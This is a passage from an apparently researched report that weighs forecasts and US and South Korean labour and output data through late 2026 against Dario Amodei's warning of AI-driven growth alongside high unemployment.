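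Even if every economist expected AI to advance rapidly, most of the disagreement about jobs would therefore remain. The test may overstate this somewhat, because each scenario covers a wide range. Two people who both expect rapid progress could have quite different AI systems in mind, so some of their disagreement about jobs would actually be about AI.

The forecasts closest to Amodei's 5 percent growth and 10 percent unemployment come from the AI company staff and policy researchers. In the rapid scenario, their median forecasts for 2050 are 5.3 percent growth and 8 percent unemployment. They also expect workers to receive only 40 percent of national income. The economists expect 3.5 percent growth and 6 percent unemployment.

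A separate panel of experts answered a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026. The panel's median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, twice the median in the main study, but expected about the same growth under it as the main study's median. The panel also included 51 computer scientists, whose median forecast for the rapid scenario was growth of 5 percent a year by 2030 and a participation rate of 57.4 percent. They are the only group whose forecast reaches Amodei's lower growth figure that soon, and only if AI becomes better than people at most tasks.

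The main study's forecasts may be too cautious. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have drawn people's answers towards past values. The sample is also small, as only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts finished the survey, and the final sample included just two of the well-known economists they had hoped to recruit. Adjusting the economists' results for experience and region changed the main forecasts little, but no adjustment can recover the views of people who lacked the time or interest for an eight-hour survey.

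### What the public's answers imply

Anthropic surveyed 10,980 Americans in August 2026 for the launch of its economic model. The typical answers imply that GDP in 2030 will be about 10 percent higher than it would be without AI, and that unemployment will be near 5 percent. Growth without AI is 2 percent a year in the model, so the economy would have to grow 4 to 5 percent a year from mid-2026 to reach that level of GDP. This is close to the 5 percent growth in Amodei's scenario, but the implied unemployment rate is only about half of his 10 percent.

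Anthropic explains that its model calculated growth and unemployment from respondents' answers to five questions about AI: what tasks it will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much it will do by itself, how much more productive it will make people, and how long displaced workers will take to find new jobs. The respondents did not forecast either number themselves, so someone could give all five typical answers and still be surprised by the result, or reject it. The results also depend on the model's assumptions about wages and capital, which the public did not choose.

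When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about growth, the median answer was 2.4 percent. AI improved between the two surveys, which may explain some of the difference, but the form of the question probably matters more. People who think about the whole economy start from the growth they are used to, while those who think about tasks may not realise how much growth their answers imply. Those who think about tasks may also overestimate how much AI will do, since few can observe the work of a whole country.

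About a tenth of Anthropic's respondents gave answers in line with the extreme scenario, in which unemployment reaches 11.9 percent. That share is not the probability the public assigns to the outcome, because the other respondents could consider it anything from impossible to fairly likely without making it their main expectation.

Nolan also reported that respondents were increasingly worried about younger generations and entry-level jobs, which matches the part of Amodei's warning he has repeated most consistently. The Anthropic Public Record, an earlier and larger survey of 51,993 Americans conducted in November and December 2025, covered hopes and fears about AI, including job loss. Fear of losing a job is a poor substitute for a forecast, since people can reasonably worry about something they think is unlikely.

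### Scenario workshops

The Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on how to share the gains from AI, held a workshop in 2026 at the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington. About 40 economists, officials and technologists discussed a future in which the American economy nearly doubles while underemployment rises.

That future resembles Amodei's, but underemployment covers people who work fewer hours than they want and, under many definitions, people in jobs well below their skills. The unemployment rate counts them as employed, so the workshop's scenario could occur in a country with 5 percent unemployment.

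The organisers asked participants to assume this outcome and work out what they would do, not to predict whether it would happen. A forecaster says how likely an outcome is, and other people can later check whether events given a 10 percent chance happened about a tenth of the time. A scenario exercise, like a fire drill, can be useful even if the outcome is unlikely, so the number of experts who attend is not evidence that the scenario is likely.

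Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* makes this distinction. The organisation, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, uses scenarios to test people's assumptions and to let them discuss a concrete future rather than debate probabilities in the abstract. It held a different workshop with the Windfall Trust in Washington on 29 and 30 July 2026. According to its *Planning for More Than One Future*, 46 leaders from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations attended. They considered two futures set in 2030, one with slow AI progress and one with fast, and looked for steps worth taking in 2026 in either case.

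Amodei's Davos remark is closer to a scenario than a forecast because he gave no probability or date. His earlier warning to Axios is easier to check, but because he said "could", he can still answer that he was only describing a possibility.

### Disagreement among AI leaders

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects Amodei's warnings about jobs. He says Amodei does not understand how technological revolutions affect the labour market. He advises people to ignore AI scientists on this subject, including himself, and listen to economists who have spent their careers studying it.

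The economists in the forecasting study mostly support LeCun's scepticism about mass unemployment. But his argument is about who is qualified to make the forecast, so it can't show that the forecast is wrong. Economists know more than AI developers about how firms and workers responded to earlier technologies. That knowledge is less useful if AI can do both the old jobs and the new ones, which developers may recognise sooner than economists.

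When they considered all possibilities, the AI company staff and policy researchers in the study expected the same growth by 2030 as the economists did. In the rapid scenario, they expected only slightly faster growth than the economists did, so working in AI does not by itself lead people to Amodei's view.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used to hold a view closer to Amodei's. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he expected whole classes of jobs to disappear while the world quickly became much richer. Karger and colleagues cite him, Amodei and Jamie Dimon as prominent figures warning of upheaval. In 2026, Altman said that AI had displaced fewer workers than he had expected by then.

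Altman's change of mind is some evidence against the fastest forecasts, because he had expected AI to affect jobs sooner and had good information about what his company's models could do. It is weaker evidence about 2030, because companies may take several years to reorganise their work around a new model, and the AI of 2030 will be more capable than the AI he was judging. Altman and Amodei both sell AI, so they have reasons to describe it as powerful and to reassure customers and governments about jobs. It is therefore unclear which way their commercial interests would bias their forecasts.

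### The forecasters' record

People who expected rapid AI progress have been more accurate than cautious forecasters. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, developments the leaders predicted for six months ahead usually happened within six to 18 months.

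Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of 90 billion dollars by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached 100 billion in July. Todd reports that he himself had expected AI to solve 32 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

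Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress was slower than in their own scenario, which had AI moving from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted speed, and in July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75 percent after more data came in. This is compatible with Todd's result, since their scenario predicted much faster progress than most forecasts did.

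Researchers often measure AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, using tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, but real work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks there than the popular charts predict, and that the gap has been growing. This matters for jobs because an employer deciding whether to replace someone cares about performance on the messy work. Still, these companies are getting a lot of useful work from AI, so the data support a slower loss of jobs more than no loss at all.

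In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania points out that forecasting AI and forecasting its effect on the economy are different skills. He thinks people who predicted fast improvement in AI have clearly been right, and finds it puzzling that large effects on growth and jobs have not followed. AI company revenue is not a good test of economic forecasts, because a firm's payment to an AI company looks the same whether the firm is buying AI to replace staff, to help them or to try something new.

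AI researchers expect a long delay between AI being able to do work and employers using it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a large survey in which their median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the technology, was 2116, almost 70 years later. In the previous survey, researchers had given 2164 for full automation, so their answers are far too unstable to use as a timetable, but the gap shows how differently people answer when asked about jobs rather than machines.

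If forecasters have been too pessimistic about AI, the 14 percent chance that economists gave the rapid scenario is probably too low. But even raising it to 100 percent would increase their median unemployment forecast for 2030 only from 5 to 6 percent. For unemployment to reach Amodei's 10 percent, the economists would have to be wrong about how very capable AI will affect workers, and no forecaster has a track record on that question yet.

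## Data on output and jobs through late 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, not far below the 5 percent in Amodei's scenario. Unemployment, however, fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent a year later. Employers are hiring few people, and young workers in jobs that AI can partly do have fared badly, but economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

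### The latest American figures

The quarterly growth rates below come from BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), and the 2025 growth figure from MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026). The job figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). The Tribune reported the productivity figures and the workers' share of output.

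| Statistic | Latest reading | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, annual rate | 4.3 percent (third quarter of 2026) | 2.2 percent (second quarter) |
| GDP growth over four quarters | Roughly 2.2 percent | 2.1 percent in 2025 |
| Growth in output per hour over four quarters, businesses outside farming | 2.1 percent | 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019 |
| Monthly change in payroll jobs | −6,000 (November) | +70,000 on average in 2026, +9,700 in 2025 |
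| Unemployment rate | 4.0 percent (November) | 4.5 percent (November 2025) |
| Labour force | 170.5 million (November) | 171.5 million (November 2025) |
| Workers' share of output, businesses outside farming | 53.0 percent (third quarter) | Lowest since records began in 1947 |

The government's Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) reports the 4.3 percent as an annualised rate, so output rose by about 1.1 percent between the second and third quarters. Growth this fast can be brief. It also reached 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and then dropped to 0.2 percent by the fourth, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). Growth would have to average about 5.2 percent over the following three quarters to reach 5 percent for the full year beginning with the third quarter of 2026.

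BEA first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent, then raised it to 4.3 percent, largely because of new data on software prices (The Rio Times, *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%*, 2026). If software prices rose less than statisticians had thought, the same spending bought more software, so real output was higher. The growth rate therefore depends partly on how they measure those prices. Real gross domestic income, which adds up what people and companies earn, rose by 4.4 percent, but it is only a partial check on the growth rate because BEA adjusts it for inflation with the same price data.

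Businesses outside farming raised output at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the third quarter with only 0.1 percent more hours of work. Rapid automation could produce this pattern, but the pattern would have to last to fit Amodei's scenario. Over four quarters, output per hour grew at only about a third of the rate that his milder scenario would require for five years. BLS calculated the quarterly figures before BEA raised its estimate of output, so BLS will probably revise productivity upwards too.

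Workers' share of output has fallen, which is consistent with Amodei's warning about inequality. Hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose 1.0 percent over four quarters, about half as much as productivity. But the share had been drifting down since around 2000, long before companies could use generative AI.

### How weak hiring and low unemployment coexist

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. BLS also lowered its figures for September and October by 78,000. Job growth averaged 70,000 a month for the year, less than half the 166,000 a month of 2023 and 2024.

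Unemployment has stayed low because the labour force has almost stopped growing, as more people retire and the Trump administration restricts immigration. The OECD (2026) describes the result as a fall in the "breakeven" pace of job creation, the number of new jobs a month that keeps the unemployment rate steady. If the labour force grows by 160,000 people a month, employers have to add about 154,000 jobs a month to hold unemployment at 4 percent. If it grows by only 0.04 percent a year, as the Federal Reserve's data on the potential labour force imply for 2026, fewer than 6,000 a month are enough. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports economists' estimates of a breakeven pace of zero to 40,000 jobs a month, compared with more than 150,000 in 2024.

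The labour force shrank by about 1.04 million people in the year to November. The number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to about 6.9 million while employment stayed close to 163.6 million, so the whole fall in unemployment came from people leaving the labour force. Part of the labour force decline may be statistical, because BLS updates its population estimates each January without revising earlier months.

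Too few people have left the labour force to hide unemployment anywhere near Amodei's 10 percent. If all 1.04 million who left had lost a job to AI and kept looking for another, unemployment would be about 4.6 percent. Adding the 5.5 million people outside the labour force who say they want a job, whatever their reason for not looking, gives about 7 percent. Their number fell by 547,000 in November. The number of people who had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them also fell, to 328,000, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026).

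The ages of people leaving the labor force also suggest retirement more than AI. In the first quarter of 2026, 83.9 percent of people aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work, more than before the pandemic, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Economic Policy Statements to TBAC* (2026). Among people aged 55 and over, the rate was 37.3 percent, the lowest since 2005.

A shortage of workers can't fully explain weak hiring, though, because employers competing for scarce workers would normally raise pay faster. Hourly wages rose only 3 percent in the year to November, the smallest increase in almost six years. Demand for workers has probably weakened as well. Employers had 7.7 million openings in October, about 1.09 for each unemployed person, but uncertainty about AI and the war with Iran has made some of them slow to fill those jobs.

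People with jobs are mostly keeping them. New claims for unemployment benefits fell in late November to their lowest level in more than 57 years. The Treasury describes a labour market with few hires and few layoffs, in which firms appear to let staff numbers fall as people leave and rely on higher productivity to raise output. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. Slow hiring can continue for years without many layoffs if enough workers retire, but it shows more in the unemployment rate if many new workers enter the labour force.

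### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Companies spend money on data centres and the machines inside them, and people who use AI produce more. Only the second can replace workers on a large scale. Construction adds jobs while it lasts, because data centres need workers to pour concrete and install wiring.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, used the Federal Reserve's FRB/US model to estimate the effect of the construction. He compared the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment had followed its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above the trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. But companies import about 75 percent of what they buy, mostly computers, and imports don't count towards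 American GDP. The remaining quarter is worth about 0.3 percent of GDP.

The model also allows for the wages that the construction generates and for the higher interest rates that follow from extra demand. Its result is still about 0.3 percent:

| What the simulation includes | GDP, third quarter of 2026 | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre spending | 0.3 percent higher | About 0.1 points lower |
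| Data centre spending and the rise in AI-related share prices | 0.6 percent higher | About 0.3 points lower |

These are total effects since mid-2024, so even the larger one has added only about 0.3 points a year to growth. If data centre spending kept rising by half a percent of GDP each year, GDP would be only about 0.7 percent higher by the end of 2028. If the boom ended and the share-price gains disappeared, growth would be about half a point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Furman warns that these estimates come from one model and that the import share could be higher than 75 percent.

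The Treasury estimates a much larger contribution, attributing over a third of growth in 2025 and about half in the first quarter of 2026 to AI-driven investment. Its estimate includes software and appears not to subtract imported equipment. It is therefore a reasonable measure of how much companies are spending, but a poor guide to how much smaller the American economy would be without the boom.

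Evidence of growth from using AI is harder to find. Furman sees signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. The OECD gives AI more credit because it thinks AI-related investment has given each worker more equipment to work with. Under either explanation, the use of AI tools may have done little so far to raise national output.

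Experiments on individual tasks often find large productivity gains from AI. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes a call centre where an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent, and a trial in which programmers using AI finished a task 56 percent faster. These gains are consistent with small national effects if AI speeds up only a few of the economy's tasks. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80 percent of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed headcount or improved productivity.

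### Unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI

National unemployment could be low even if AI was putting people out of work, because other industries might be hiring. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, looked for such hidden job losses in his July 2026 essay. According to Lichtenberg, he used government data to compare workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers whose jobs contain few. If AI was causing unemployment, it should have risen more in the first group, but McCrory found no such difference.

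SIEPR made a similar comparison using a measure of AI exposure that does not depend on Claude. Since 2022, unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth, which a general slowdown explains better than AI does.

McCrory attributes the small effect to AI's uneven abilities. Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the Labor Department's database, and complicated work still needs people to direct the AI and catch its mistakes. He also found that people who know more about a subject get better results from Claude, which makes expertise more useful. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," he wrote, referring only to the effect of AI.

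Amodei, McCrory's boss, had sounded much more worried a month earlier, in June. He argued that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for government responses including wage insurance and a universal basic income. The two men agree that entry-level workers are the most vulnerable. They differ most clearly over the next year or so, because McCrory's forecast runs to July 2027, which falls within the one to five years Amodei gave in May 2025. The data support McCrory so far, as unemployment has fallen another 0.2 points from the June rate of 4.2 percent used in his essay.

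Comparisons between occupations can understate AI's effect on unemployment. The government's survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so these comparisons leave out graduates who have never had one. A dismissed programmer who takes a warehouse job may also keep someone else from getting it, which raises unemployment in an occupation that AI has not affected. These problems could hide a modest effect, but probably not several million unemployed office workers.

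The Budget Lab at Yale University examines whether people are moving between occupations faster than they did when computers and the internet spread. A common measure is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the earlier mix of occupations. If office jobs fell from 60 to 57 percent of employment and other jobs rose from 40 to 43 percent, that share would be 3 percent.

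The mix changed slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 than in some earlier periods, according to *ИИ пока не изменил рынок труда США* (2026), an account of the lab's work. But the change had begun to speed up before companies used AI widely. The lab also found no relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its employment or unemployment.

Those 33 months ended in August 2025, before the most capable AI agents were available. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Small effects at this stage are compatible even with the extreme scenario in the Anthropic Institute's model.

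### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence that AI has reduced employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) compares workers of different ages in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. It uses monthly data on individual workers through September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States.

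Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, which include software development and customer service, fell by 16 percent relative to less exposed ones. If young employment had risen 5 percent in the less exposed jobs, for example, it would have fallen about 12 percent in the exposed ones. The researchers compared jobs within the same firm, because a company that loses a big customer may stop hiring young people for any job.

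Experienced workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and the declines were concentrated where AI automates work instead of augmenting it. The result also held when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology companies and jobs that people can do from home. This pattern matches Amodei's warning about entry-level office work more closely than any national statistic does.

Even so, a decline of this size would barely affect the unemployment rate. If 4 million people aged 22 to 25 worked in exposed occupations (an illustrative figure), a 16 percent loss would be 640,000 jobs, or about 0.4 percent of the labour force. Some of the people affected would find other work or return to university.

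The timing of the decline raises doubts about AI as the cause. Hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI began to fall around 2022, when AI could do little of their work. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. SIEPR cites two papers in which the drop in hiring begins between those dates. Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Remote work makes it harder for new staff to learn from colleagues, which gives employers another reason to prefer experienced workers.

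Brynjolfsson and colleagues later controlled for these and other explanations and found no notable decline among young workers until 2024. This removes much of the apparent effect in the first two years, but it makes AI a more plausible cause of the remaining decline, because by 2024 the models were better and many more companies used them.

Other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young people, using American résumés, job advertisements and employment records, as well as British data. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be limited to ADP's customers. But these declines also begin in 2022, so the studies don't settle whether AI was responsible.

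The unemployment rate for recent graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. McCrory also found that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs had softened over the previous year. But demand for software developers may be recovering, since online job advertisements for them grew faster than for other occupations in the year to July 2026. The extra advertisements may not help beginners if employers want senior staff.

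Studies disagree on whether AI has affected pay more than employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use Claude. It found that real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers adjusted the number of young workers more than their pay. An average for a whole occupation can hide a loss of junior jobs if employers hire more experienced people instead.

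Edlich and Slok's result may also reflect a slowdown in raises for low-paid workers, who had received unusually large ones when employers were short of staff after the pandemic. The effect is largest for the lowest-paid workers and for service workers, and it does not appear among top earners, even though AI is best known for doing the work of well-paid professionals.

Advertised pay has risen faster in jobs more exposed to AI. Business Today's *US jobs paradox* (2026) describes research by the job site Indeed that found a premium of 5.7 percent since ChatGPT's release. The premium falls to 4.7 percent when Indeed compares each job title with its own past pay, and to 2.4 percent after allowing for seniority. It is much smaller for entry-level jobs than for senior ones. If AI does the junior work and makes experienced people more productive, that would explain both the higher pay and the missing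 entry-level jobs.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. It also estimated that construction related to data centres employed 319,000 more people than the industry's earlier trend would suggest, up from 212,000 in June. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) warns against subtracting one number from the other. The construction figure starts in 2022 and estimates how many extra people have jobs, while the layoff figure adds up announcements, some of which companies may never have carried out.

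The layoffs are small compared with ordinary turnover. They average about 5,000 a month, while American employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026. Announced cuts attributed to AI rose from 54,836 in 2025 to 142,393 in the first eleven months of 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The 2026 figure is still only about 13,000 a month, less than 1 percent of all layoffs.

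Challenger's monthly figures are also very uneven:

| Month in 2026 | Announced job cuts attributed to AI |
|---|---|
| May | 38,579 |
| August | 3,462 |
| October | 1,265 |
| November | 20,992 |

A few large companies can account for most of a month's job cuts attributed to AI, so the thirtyfold drop between May and October does not mean that AI became that much less able to replace workers. In February, for example, the payments company Block announced more than 4,000 cuts, nearly half its workforce, and said that AI allowed smaller teams to do more.

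Employers have reasons to attribute layoffs to AI. A company that says it is automating sounds more modern than one that admits it hired too many people during the pandemic, and investors may prefer that explanation. Some companies cut staff to free money for buying AI, so AI caused those layoffs even though it did not take over the workers' tasks. Sam Altman has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs.

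A count of announcements may also include people who kept their jobs, because plans can go wrong. Meta scaled back parts of a project meant to create smaller, AI-supported teams after employees resisted and concerns arose about productivity, reliability and security.

The same counts leave out jobs that disappear without a layoff. SIEPR reports that, according to human resources executives, AI's effects are clearer when companies combine roles or decide not to hire. If AI mainly keeps young people from getting their first job, layoff counts will miss most of its effect on employment.

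Surveys that ask every company about its staff avoid the bias of relying on dramatic announcements. In Census Bureau data, only 5 percent of firms report that AI has had any effect on employment, and equal numbers report gains and losses. A large Danish study that linked workers' use of AI to employers' records found changes in tasks but none yet in employment, hours or earnings. Another study found that employment at American firms grew by 10 percent in the two years after they adopted AI. AI may have contributed little to that growth, since companies that are already growing may be the first to buy new tools.

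Job gains and losses by industry look a little like the shift Amodei predicts toward physical work and away from knowledge work. Employment in finance, insurance and property has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025, while manufacturing has gained 117,000 jobs since December 2025, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* (2026). High interest rates, which reduce mortgage lending and property sales, could explain much of the decline in finance.

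### South Korea's chip boom

South Korea comes closer than the United States to fast growth that leaves some workers behind. It exports the memory chips that AI data centres need. In the second quarter of 2026, its nominal GDP was 26.4 percent higher than a year earlier, the largest increase in 47 years, according to The Korea Times' *'I feel sorry toward my parents'*. Most of that increase came from higher prices. Forecasts put real growth for 2026 at 3.3 percent, the fastest since 2021 but well below the 5 percent in Amodei's scenario.

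Young people have not shared in the boom. In August, 44.1 percent of people aged 15 to 29 had a job, and the rate had fallen for 28 months in a row. The number of young people in work was 143,000 lower than a year earlier, while total employment was 184,000 higher, so employment among people aged 30 and over rose by about 327,000. The employment rate for everyone aged 15 to 64 was 70.4 percent, the highest for any August since records began in 1989.

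Seoul Shinmun (2026) reports an unemployment rate of 8.3 percent for graduates in their twenties, the highest since the early pandemic. The number of unemployed people looking for their first job rose for the first time in seven years, to 56,000.

South Korea's central bank found that 211,000 jobs for young people disappeared between July 2022 and July 2025, with 98.6 percent of the losses in industries highly exposed to AI. This doesn't establish that AI caused the losses. The period begins before ChatGPT's release, so the finding has the same timing problem as the American evidence. These industries may also have hired too many people during the pandemic, or may depend more on low interest rates.

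Korean employers prefer experienced workers, which would hurt young applicants even without AI. The shrinking number of young Koreans can't explain why a smaller percentage of them have jobs.

Chip exports add little employment. The Bank of Korea estimates that a billion won of final demand (about 730,000 dollars) supported 7.8 jobs throughout the economy in 2024, down from 8.2 in 2023. Inflation may explain part of the decline, because a billion won buys less each year. The bank also points out that chipmakers import much of their equipment and invest heavily abroad, and that the benefits of the boom go mainly to people with high incomes and many assets.

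In Korea, foreign demand for AI hardware raises growth, while domestic use of AI may be reducing junior jobs. Korea could have the same export boom even if no Korean company used AI. In Amodei's scenario, by contrast, the AI that replaces workers also produces the extra output.

### Readings that would show the combination emerging

Anthropic's policy framework recommends watching underemployment as well as unemployment. In the United States, 4.5 million people were working part-time in November because they could not get full-time work, 384,000 fewer than in October. For Amodei's own combination, several statistics would have to change together:

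| Statistic | Latest reading | Change that would suggest the combination |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over four quarters | About 2.2 percent | Close to 5 percent for at least a year |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0 percent, falling | A rise of about 0.1 points a month during that growth |
| Growth in output per hour over four quarters | 2.1 percent | More than 5 percent |
| Rise in unemployment since 2022, most and least exposed workers | 0.77 and 0.85 points | A clearly larger rise among the most exposed |
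| Unemployed people out of work for at least 27 weeks | 28 percent | A rising share while employers still have many openings |
| Participation at ages 25 to 54 | 83.9 percent (early 2026) | A lasting fall, which would mean that unemployment understates job loss |

If unemployment rose by 0.1 percentage points a month, it would go from 4 to 10 percent in five years. Monthly figures are too erratic to show this trend immediately, but it would be clear after a year. If GDP growth stayed above 4.4 percent during that year, the combination of growth and rising unemployment would be unlike any the United States recorded between 1949 and 1998.

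Vacancies would help show whether AI was a plausible cause of high unemployment, because openings for nurses and electricians would stay high if former office workers could not do those jobs. The gap in unemployment between workers more and less exposed to AI should also widen, among experienced workers as well as beginners.

The fast growth and high unemployment in Amodei's scenario might not arrive at the same time. In a discussion on 12 November, Furman said he was terrified that companies would lay people off in a recession and then use AI instead of rehiring them, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. Unemployment would then rise while output fell, as in any other recession. Evidence of AI's role would come in the recovery, if output grew quickly but employers still did not hire in the occupations most exposed to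 AI.
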